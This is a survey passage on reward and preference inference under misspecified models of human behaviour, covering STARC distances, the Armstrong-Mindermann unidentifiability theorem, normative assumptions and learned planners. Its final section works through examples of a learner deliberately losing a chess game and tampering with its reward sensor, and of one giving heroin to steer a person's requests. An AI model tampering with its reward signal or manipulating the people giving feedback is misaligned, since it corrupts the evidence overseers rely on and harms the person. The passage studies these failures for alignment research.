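Equivalence is a blunt standard, since it treats a reward function that slightly misorders two nearly equal policies as no better than one that reverses everything. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between reward functions with a method called STARC:

1. For each reward function, find the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
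2. Scale the result to length 1, unless it is 0.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If a person values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and cocoa at 0, a learned reward function that swaps the values of tea and coffee is at a distance of 0.5 from the person's, and one that swaps tea and cocoa is at a distance of 1. The distance also gives an upper limit on how much return a machine could lose by following the wrong reward function, as a share of the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

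Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the assumed behaviour can produce a large distance between the inferred and true reward functions. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, including the Boltzmann-rational model. With β = 1, a person who values tea 0.01 above coffee chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse them, although their reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1.

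Skalse and Abate prove that excluding small reward functions doesn't remove this problem, because large rewards can cancel through potential shaping and leave only a faint preference between policies. They agree that the case seems harmless, since someone with such a faint preference wouldn't mind getting the other cup. An error in β causes no distance, but for errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, they prove that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed.

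*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it also starts with a bad case, in which small biases in behaviour cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. For a similar case in the café, suppose distraction makes the person take the wrong cup one time in a hundred. A learner that assumes β = 1 and no distraction will infer a difference in utility of ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6, whether the real difference is 50 or 500.

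Their main positive result is that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, provided that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in the reward parameters. This means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The café shows how such a bound arises. The learner's estimate d̂ minimises the divergence from the real behaviour, and because of the curvature, any value at a distance x from d̂ has a divergence that is higher by at least (c/2) · x². The true d is one such value. Hence

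(d − d̂)² ≤ (2/c) · KL(p, q_d)

For the tea-lover with the coffee habit, the divergence at the true d is 0.24 and the curvature between d̂ and d is at least 0.197. The squared error is therefore at most 2.4, and its actual value is about 2.0. A better model of the person that halved the divergence would also halve that bound.

The bound is weak where the curvature is small. Under the assumed mapping with β = 1, someone whose d is 1 chooses tea 73.1 per cent of the time. If they actually choose it one percentage point less often, the estimate of d falls to 0.95. Someone whose d is 5 would choose tea 99.3 per cent of the time, and the same error lowers the estimate to 4.08.

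The condition fails when the reward function is ambiguous. The drinker and the stroller are equally likely to produce any given behaviour, so the likelihood is flat between them and c is 0. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have such ambiguities. They also object to Hong and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance to compare reward functions. By that measure, the two people with faint and opposite preferences are almost identical, while two tea-lovers whose utilities differ only in scale may be far apart.

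Hong and colleagues tested their theory in a grid world and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Using demonstrations from real people and from simulated people with known biases, they found that more accurate models of the person gave more accurate rewards. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, because their guarantees must hold for every possible reward function. As they point out, a single bad pair of reward functions breaks a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with most others. Their theorems don't show how often a slightly wrong mapping leads to a bad result. But the coffee habit reversed the answer in the simplest possible setting, without strange or enormous rewards, because it was strong and always pushed in the same direction.

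### Biases that the learner leaves out

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many kinds of bias to compare their effects. They wrote each bias as a change to the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. For instance, an optimistic person overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. In one experiment, they generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. The learner used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 reward functions after seeing up to 30 of the simulated person's actions.

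A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Chan and colleagues score a posterior by its log loss, −ln P(truth). In the café example with the coffee habit, a learner that keeps its prior of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, and the one that has watched 100 choices has a loss of about 20.

The learner did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with only roughly the right strength, than when it assumed noise. This supports the optimistic view, but only for designers who know what type of bias to expect.

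Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the learner models the bias correctly. At some strength, every bias they tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses gave better inference than perfect rationality. In a driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they value speed. A myopic driver who values speed starts to overtake on the right, so a learner that knows about the myopia can infer whether the driver values speed.

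### Options, information and plans

The learner may also be right about how the person chooses but wrong about which options the person has. Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assumed set of options overlaps with the real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. If the person picks something the learner thought impossible, the learner can easily notice the error and fall back on safe behaviour. Otherwise it has no direct sign that its set is wrong.

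In simulated grid worlds, the median loss was 0 for every class of error, because the learner's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its policy. The average loss was much higher when the person's actual options and the options the learner assumed each included some that the other lacked, and the person couldn't choose the best one. At its worst, this kind of error can make the learner infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, but has noticed only the coffee and the water. They will usually take coffee. A learner that assumes they were choosing between tea and coffee will treat each choice of coffee as evidence that they prefer coffee to tea.

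Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors cancel on average. A learner that assumes too few options may do better or worse than one that assumes the right set, and swapping the real and assumed sets exactly reverses the effect. The expected loss is therefore 0 if the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one. Designers' mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced, since people often overlook options that a designer can see.

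A more realistic test simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to read "goal" as "end". The best route in this grid avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through some lava instead. The learner treated the safe route as one the person had considered and rejected. Its return was 0.666 lower than that of a learner given the real options, in a grid where reaching the goal was worth 2.

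Steinhardt and Evans describe similar errors about actions, information and plans. A learner that wrongly treats an action as available to a person may infer that the person preferred not to take it. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, a learner that treats the blow as a choice has already made an assumption about the pilot's mind.

An observer can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows or believes. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong packet, or may want its side effects. A person who keeps forgetting their password and resetting it could look like someone who enjoys resetting passwords. Models that assume people have false beliefs don't readily explain why they forget some strings of characters and remember others.

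Steinhardt and Evans also tested inference on an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R that the learner has to infer. Waiting slightly lowers the reward, so a rational person would start at once or not at all. Alice waits until the last possible day. Under a model in which she is rational apart from an unknown amount of noise, the inference after six days gives very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finishes it after all, the whole sequence is explained as noise, and the estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. Under a second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, the probability that she doesn't care enough never becomes high.

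Long plans make a wrong explanation hard to detect. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes they enjoy dull work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. Suppose this model gives each day of work a probability of 0.99 and the final act 0.01. A second model includes the plan but is a little less certain of the details, and gives each of the 100 actions a probability of 0.94. The likelihood of the whole sequence is then about 1.8 times higher under the wrong explanation. Company records may make this worse, because they may show a student reading course notes online but not the exam or the job that followed.

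With a correct understanding of the student's goal, one could in principle predict finer details, such as which notes the student reads. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but point out that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models built on the underlying mechanism. For years, for example, the language models that best predicted the next word largely ignored grammatical structure.

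### Guarding against an unknown error

If the designer doesn't know what is wrong with the mapping, the learner can give the feedback less weight. Pier Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker set out a general framework for such posteriors in 2016. A simple version raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(u | f) ∝ P(u) · P(f | u)^η

With η = 0.1, the learner that doesn't know about the coffee habit has average log odds of −2 after 100 choices instead of −20, which gives the truth a probability of 0.12 instead of two in a billion. But the power doesn't change which candidate is closest to the data, so a thousand choices bring the log odds back to −20. In 2019, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed shrinking the power as data accumulate, to *a* / (*a* + *n*) after *n* choices. The learner is then never more confident than *a* choices at full power would make it. With *a*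 = 10, the average log odds never fall below −2. However, this also limits the learner's confidence when its mapping is correct.

Developers of language models limit what the model does with a doubtful reward instead. Liu and colleagues explain that they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the objective is

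E_π[r] − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective chooses each answer with probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r / τ). Suppose a café machine initially serves tea 80 per cent of the time, and the learner has wrongly inferred that coffee is better by 0.41. With τ = 1, the machine still serves tea 73 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.1, it serves tea only 6 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore helps only as far as the initial policy was good, and it holds back correct changes as well.

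Knowing where the feedback is unreliable might also help. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies comparisons that are informative only in a fraction α of contexts, where they may also be biased. The proofs compare two possible worlds that differ in which answer is better in those contexts. Gaikwad derives a minimum loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, and argues that a learner that can flag these contexts can find the right answer with about 1/(αε²) comparisons, where ε is the strength of the bias.

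This argument has a gap. In the first world, annotators pick the better answer with probability ½ + ε, and in the second they pick it with probability ½ − ε. Since the better answer in one world is the worse one in the other, annotators pick any given answer with the same probability in both. Similarly, a tea-lover and a coffee-lover who drinks tea out of habit look the same if both take tea 60 per cent of the time. Neither flagging the contexts nor collecting more comparisons can separate the two worlds. The learner would also need to know whether annotators tend to pick the better answer or the worse one.

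A flag can still be useful if there is also reliable feedback about the same preference. Suppose the tea-lover chooses coffee out of habit only in the morning, and chooses by taste alone in the afternoon. On average, a morning choice lowers the log odds of the truth by 0.2, and an afternoon choice raises them by 0.46. A learner that uses all the choices will infer the wrong preference if more than about 70 per cent of them come from the morning. If the morning choices are flagged as unreliable, the learner can discard them and learn from the afternoon choices, as long as the person has the same tastes all day.

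## Can the mapping be learned together with the utility function?

A designer who can't write down the right mapping might let the learner infer it from the feedback, along with the utility function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do this for the noise parameter by putting a prior on it. A learner could go further and also infer what kinds of mistakes the person makes.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

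In 2015 Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem". A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Real learners have far less to work with, yet Christiano considers even this version wide open.

The learner already has a table that predicts everything the person will do, so watching them for longer adds nothing. If someone who prefers tea takes coffee out of habit 60 per cent of the time, a machine that imitates the table will serve coffee just as often. To do better, the learner must know that choosing coffee is a mistake, which the table doesn't show. Christiano concludes that modelling the person's mistakes is the main part of the problem, and he doubts that a model of them would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

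In narrow domains, people may behave almost rationally, and a simple model of their errors can be good enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The survey compares inverse reinforcement learning with its counterpart in economics, and both fields start by assuming that people choose rationally. Christiano accepts this for driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company.

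### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy is then

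π = p(R)

As in Christiano's problem, the learner knows the policy π completely. It looks for pairs (p, R) of a planner and a reward function that would produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

A Bayesian learner meets the same obstacle when it calculates the likelihood of the behaviour, which is an average over planners:

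P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

It can't compute this without a prior over planners, and by choosing that prior a designer could make any reward function look likely.

Two planners are enough to show the problem in the café example. Suppose β can be 1 or −1. A person with β = −1 chooses the worse option more often than the better one.

| Person | Probability of choosing tea |
|---|---|
| Tea-lover, β = 1 | 0.73 |
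| Coffee-lover, β = −1 | 0.73 |
| Tea-lover, β = −1 | 0.27 |
| Coffee-lover, β = 1 | 0.27 |

If the person takes tea 27 per cent of the time, the learner will soon rule out the first two candidates. The other two give every sequence of choices the same likelihood, so the odds between them never change. A learner that starts with all four equally likely ends up with a probability of 1/2 that the person is a tea-lover. If its prior gives β = −1 a probability of 0.01, whatever the person's taste, it ends up with a probability of 0.01 that the person is a tea-lover.

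This ambiguity also appears when researchers infer the reliability of paid annotators. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each annotator a reliability β between −1 and 1, where 0 describes someone who answers at random and −1 someone who answers adversarially. Suppose nine annotators agree with each other and a tenth tends to contradict them. Nine honest annotators and one adversary fit the data exactly as well as nine adversaries and one honest annotator with the opposite rewards. A learner can infer who agrees with whom, but it needs a further assumption, such as that most annotators are honest, to infer who is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets an annotator's reliability vary with the context and learns it jointly with the rewards. This captures differences in expertise, but unless something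 fixes the sign of the reliability, reversing it in every context along with the rewards fits the data equally well.

A second environment let the learner tell the drinker from the stroller, but it doesn't help here, because someone who reliably pursues the opposite of what they want can do so in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether a learner could at least act safely without knowing the reward function. They apply a theorem about a policy's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return), which Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible:

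max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_π',R Reg(π', R)

In the café, suppose the drink the person wants has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of −1. A machine that always serves tea has a regret of 2 if the person wants coffee, which is the maximum. A machine that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever drink the person wants, and no policy has a better worst case.

### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

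These results may seem unfair because they take seriously a planner that always does the opposite of what its owner wants. Scientists also face many explanations that fit their data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore give the learner a simplicity prior. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Under the usual form of this prior, each additional bit of length halves a pair's probability.

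Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity favours the wrong explanations. They identify three degenerate pairs of mapping and utility function that fit any behaviour. Suppose a person wants tea every day and orders it, except on Fridays, when the smell of freshly roasted coffee tempts them into ordering coffee instead. The table compares the three pairs with the explanation most people would give for this behaviour.

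| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What the learner would serve |
|---|---|---|
| tea every day | sensibly, but gives in to temptation on Fridays | tea every day |
| nothing | follows a fixed routine, whatever they want | anything |
| to do exactly what they do | always takes what they want most at that moment | coffee on Fridays, tea otherwise |
| to do the opposite of what they do | always takes what they want least at that moment | tea on Fridays, coffee otherwise |

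The proof that the last three are simple goes as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy π itself.
2. A short program can build each degenerate pair out of π. For the third row, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, then adds the instruction to take the action with the highest reward.
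3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest pair of all.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the intended pair is much more complex, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, in anchoring, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the number came from people's social security numbers, and its effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to account for such differences, while the degenerate pairs contain no information about biases beyond the behaviour itself. If the intended pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate pair, its prior probability is about 10³⁰ times smaller, and no observed behaviour can make up the difference.

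Flipping the sign of the intended reward function and pairing it with a planner that does the opposite of the intended one gives another pair that fits. The two pairs have similar complexity because a program needs only a short addition to reverse both parts.

The argument also applies to other measures of simplicity. A prior that also penalises slow programs still favours the explanation that the person wants nothing and is following a routine, since following the routine takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function leaves at least one degenerate pair, because each such pair has one trivial part. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that even a requirement that the two parts be about equally complex could be met by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

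### How far the simplicity argument goes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes pages to write. They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters little once there is enough data, because switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant. Here, data cannot distinguish between pairs that fit them, so collecting more does not remove the effect of the language.

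The size of the constant c matters for the same reason. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, objected that the results show little if the constant is large and asked for an upper bound. Two pairs whose lengths differ by 10 bits may count as "comparable", but their prior odds are about 1,000 to 1. So a simplicity prior could still favour the person's real reward function over its opposite, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

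A larger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. As support, they cite the complexity of human biases, disagreements between and within cultures about what is rational, and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory. None of this shows that the intended pair is more complex than the behaviour it explains. Suppose the brain contained a set of preferences and a procedure for acting on them, and the shortest program for the person's behaviour described these two parts. Every degenerate pair would then have to include that program, or a longer one, and add something to it. The intended pair would be slightly simpler than any of them, and Occam's razor might be enough to identify it.

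Complexity alone proves little, and the laws of physics are an example. They are complicated, nobody has a complete theory of them, and one can always construct a degenerate rival theory in which the laws are just a list of every event that happens. Most scientists still expect the real laws to be much shorter to describe than that list.

Whether the shortest description of human decisions divides neatly into wants and mistakes depends on how brains work. Christiano describes these decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, which makes a neat division less likely. If there were one, the wants might turn out to be something like reproductive success, which most people wouldn't want a machine to pursue for them.

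Errors of this kind also matter more than they do in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. This theory and general relativity make the same predictions, so no experiment could tell them apart and an engineer could use either. But two utility functions that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine to serve different drinks.

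### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so this agreement must depend on shared assumptions about wants and rationality that didn't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner needs some too.

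In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that favours one pair over another when both predict the same behaviour. In Bayes' rule, it can be a different prior or an extra update when certain evidence appears. In the café, "people choose what they want more often than not" is a normative assumption that rules out β = −1. Observation can't confirm or refute it, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of what the person wants. The designer can only ask whether the definition gives results that people would accept on reflection.

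One possible source of evidence is what people say they regret. Suppose the person orders coffee and then says, "I wish I'd had tea." If the designer assumes that such statements are right nine times out of ten, this statement multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 9, whatever the learner believes about β. Two independent statements multiply the odds by 81. The learner can distinguish the two people whose choices looked identical because the designer has supplied a mapping for statements of regret.

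That mapping can be wrong too. In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If expressed regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword. But they may be talking to a beloved relative who has just given them the present, and politeness could explain their words. Even if what they say is accurate, they may not be rational. They might want the sword, intend to lie about it and fail. More evidence would help, because if the person repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says they wanted it, a rational planner is a simpler explanation than one that fails at each task in a different way.

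Answers to direct questions have a similar limitation. People mislead others and themselves, and a database of statements labelled "honest" or "biased" consists of further human judgements. A second *Normative assumptions* essay proposes to begin with the emotions and stories through which people explain themselves, and use them to interpret the answers. It compares three cases in which a buyer changes their offer for a product:

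- The buyer has just heard an irrelevant number.
- The seller has insulted or complimented the buyer.
- The seller has done so in front of an audience.

Most people would call the first a bias, and many would call the third rational, even though the change in the offer could be the same in all three. They judge by whether they think the cause is worth caring about, and the essay concedes that different cultures would draw this line in different places.

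Evidence about how a person decides could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but examining how Alice reasoned would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence.

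An assumption that uses such evidence can be much simpler than the preferences it reveals. *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short test that searches a program's code for one part that assigns numbers to histories and another that chooses actions by those numbers. If it finds them, it returns the first part as the reward function, however complicated that part is. This test would find nothing in a human brain. A better test would have to identify which brain activity represents a want, so somebody would need to specify another mapping, from brain activity to its meaning.

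Some kinds of extra feedback have a mapping that a designer can state more precisely. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model in which the value of an answer varies around a mean r with standard deviation s. Comparisons can't determine both numbers, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no preference. The paper adds two questions about each answer, namely whether its value exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher one τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores that correspond to the two proportions of yes. Then

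s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

For example, if 84 per cent of judgements put a cup of tea above 0 and 50 per cent put it above 1, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both about 1. The solution is unique as long as annotators apply the thresholds as the model assumes. This method would also fail if an annotator said yes whenever they meant no.

### Learning a planner from demonstrations

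Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner can infer a planner in practice. They represented the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies. The network takes an environment and a reward function and outputs a policy. The learner can adjust the network, and likewise the reward functions, until the policies match the person's.

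Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. They assumed throughout that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. That alone does not remove the reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the person's reward function in some tasks. It first fits the planner to those tasks, then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards in the others.
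- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Six of the twelve simulated demonstrators planned without noise: one was optimal, one was short-sighted, two discounted the future hyperbolically, one was overconfident about what would happen next and one was underconfident. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the learner saw 8,000 of their policies. In the first method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The score is the reward the learner earns by planning optimally with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

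| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, starts near optimal and learns both together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learns both together from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
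| Exact planning algorithm, assumes a nearly optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, mostly because it didn't require knowing whether the person was noisy. For demonstrators without noise, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimality, and the exact algorithm beat them all by about 9 points. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their conclusion fits the noisy demonstrators less well, because the exact algorithm did badly on them. An exact algorithm that allows for noise would be a fairer comparison for that group.

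The learner with the random start makes no assumption about the person's competence. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, the learner with the random start predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The learner that started near optimal predicted 64 per cent. The exact algorithm predicted only 26 per cent but earned 98 per cent of the maximum reward. A designer who chose between these learners by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one with the random start. Accuracy is hard to interpret in these grids, since several actions are often equally good, but the reversal is what one would expect from Christiano's argument.

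In an interview with Filan, Shah said it was hard to give "the same planner" a formal meaning, because one planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. The experiments relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. Filan suggested that lottery tickets could supply tasks with known rewards. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets with separate small chances of the same prize are worth twice as much as one, whatever the prize is worth to them. The learner could then estimate β from choices between tickets and use it to interpret choices between drinks.

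That works only if the person chooses tickets and drinks in the same way. Suppose the tea-lover with the coffee habit has no such habit when choosing tickets. The learner will correctly estimate that β = 1 for tickets, apply the same planner to the café and conclude that the person prefers coffee. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and they did not run tests with real people.

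### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that the person's planner stays the same. Someone who has just discovered a café will try several drinks before settling on one, and a machine with a fixed mapping would misread those early orders. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that observes such a person. After each choice, the person finds out how good it was, but the machine observes only the choice.

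Their first model allows any form of mistake as long as the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards 0. The machine can then do almost as well as the person by always repeating the person's last choice. If no single choice can lose more than 1, the machine's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the person's total loss.

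But the machine can't learn much more than the best action. Suppose the person orders tea every day. They might value tea at 1 and everything else at 0, or value all the drinks equally. Either way, they have no regret, so no method can guarantee recovering the rewards. If the café runs out of tea, the machine will have no basis for choosing another drink.

The second model assumes more, namely that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimates of the rewards and that these estimates converge on the true values. The machine records the share of past choices that went to each action and infers differences in reward from these shares, just as it would for a Boltzmann-rational person whose behaviour never changed.

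Early choices distort this estimate, but the distortion shrinks as the person makes more visits. Suppose a tea-lover with β = 1 chooses at random for the first 50 visits and then knows their own taste. After 100 visits, tea makes up about 62 per cent of the orders, and the estimated difference in utility is 0.47. After 1,000 visits the estimate is 0.94, close to the true value of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with an error bound that depends on how quickly the person learns and how rarely they take the action they choose least often.

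For this estimate, the machine must know β, including its sign, and the designer must fix the zero point of the rewards by convention. The no-regret model needs neither, but it still relies on the normative assumption that people's choices eventually show what is best for them. The model excludes the tea-lover who takes coffee out of habit 60 per cent of the time, because they lose 0.6 per visit forever. It also excludes an ordinary Boltzmann-rational tea-lover with β = 1, who continues to take coffee 27 per cent of the time. The model is also of little use for choices that people make only once or twice, such as a career, because they have little chance to learn from the result.

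## Does the inference stay sound when the learner can influence the feedback?

A learner that acts in the world affects the feedback it gets, often harmlessly. For example, a machine that offers a person both tea and coffee learns more than one that offers only tea. But a machine may also be able to pressure the person, choose whom to ask, or alter the sensor that records the answers. A learner such as Dewey's may then have an incentive to steer the evidence towards a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Whether it has this incentive depends on how it calculates the probability of each utility function.

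### Tampering with a reward sensor

Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it is capable enough to modify its own reward sensor, it can make the sensor report 1 for ever and stop caring about chess. This is called wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a learner avoids it by treating the reward as evidence about the person's utility function. Their model has four steps:

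1. The learner takes an action, which leads to a state s. The state includes the condition of the sensor.
2. The person, whose utility function is u, observes the state and emits an inner reward u(s).
3. The sensor turns the inner reward into r = d_s(u(s)). A working sensor changes nothing, while a sensor stuck at 1 reports 1 whatever the inner reward.
4. The learner sees only r and updates its beliefs about u.

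Their first design interprets every reward as if the sensor worked. Its mapping is the direct report, r = u(s). The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · Σ_r P(r | s) · Σ_u P(u | s, r) · u(s)

In the chess example, the learner can either keep the game level or lose it, and it can set the sensor in any way. The learner considers two utility functions, and the first is correct.

| What the person wants | Prior | Utility of a level game | Utility of a lost game |
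|---|---|---|---|
| the learner not to lose | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| the learner to lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the game level has a value of 0 because both utility functions give it 0. If the learner instead loses on purpose and sets the sensor to 1, it will see a reward of 1 in a lost game. Only the second utility function gives a lost game 1, so the posterior probability of that function rises from 1/3 to 1. The value of losing and setting the sensor is therefore 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, which is higher than 0, so the learner loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor.

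The same thing happens with other numbers. After a reward r, only utility functions with u(s) = r have nonzero probability, so the inner sum over u always equals r. V(a) is therefore the expected reward, and the learner behaves exactly like a reward maximiser.

### One model to predict and another to interpret

The mapping in this example omits the sensor's condition. A mapping that includes it gives r a likelihood of 1 if r = d_s(u(s)) and 0 otherwise. A sensor stuck at 1 reports 1 under both utility functions, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing and tampering then has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

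| Action | Value if the mapping ignores the sensor | Value if the mapping includes the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, with a working sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, with the sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | −1/3 |

The first learner goes wrong because it predicts the reward with one model and interprets it with another. The predictive model takes the sensor into account, so the learner is certain that it will receive a reward of 1 after tampering. But it interprets that reward using a model in which a lost game gives a reward of 1 with a probability of only 1/3. The learner gains from tampering because it can foresee a reward that it will later treat as surprising evidence.

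A learner that ignored the sensor in both models would also misread a tampered reward, but it would have no motive to tamper, because it wouldn't expect tampering to change the reward. Christiano made this argument in reply to Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), which claimed that a machine that learns rewards from human behaviour would manipulate people into confirming whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Christiano said that a machine misled by a person's words must be unaware of its own influence on those words, and so wouldn't try to use that influence. He could not construct a Bayesian agent that did what Armstrong described, and he thought it odd to build an agent with separate models.

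Another participant, jessicata, illustrated the point with heroin. The learner assigns a probability of 0.4 to the person liking heroin. A dose has a utility of 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. The learner expects the person to report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have had a dose. Giving the dose therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and provides no extra information, so the learner doesn't give it. A second, more realistic model predicts that anyone who has had heroin will ask for more. If the learner uses this model to predict the request but still interprets the request with the first model, it expects to end up with a probability of 0.73 that the person likes heroin. It then calculates the dose's expected utility as 2.27, so it gives the dose.

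Armstrong answered that a learner with a single model can do the same thing. Suppose the learner assumes that people are perfectly rational, and its candidates include a person who likes heroin only after someone has forced it on them. This candidate fits everything an addicted person does. If the learner can predict that the person will ask for more after a forced dose, it will infer beforehand that the person would like to be forced, and will give the dose to benefit them. The two models agree in this case, so the learner gains nothing by distorting its evidence. The fault is a wrong mapping, like the one that ignored the coffee habit. The person suffers the same harm as when the models disagree, but merging the models would prevent the harm only when they disagree.

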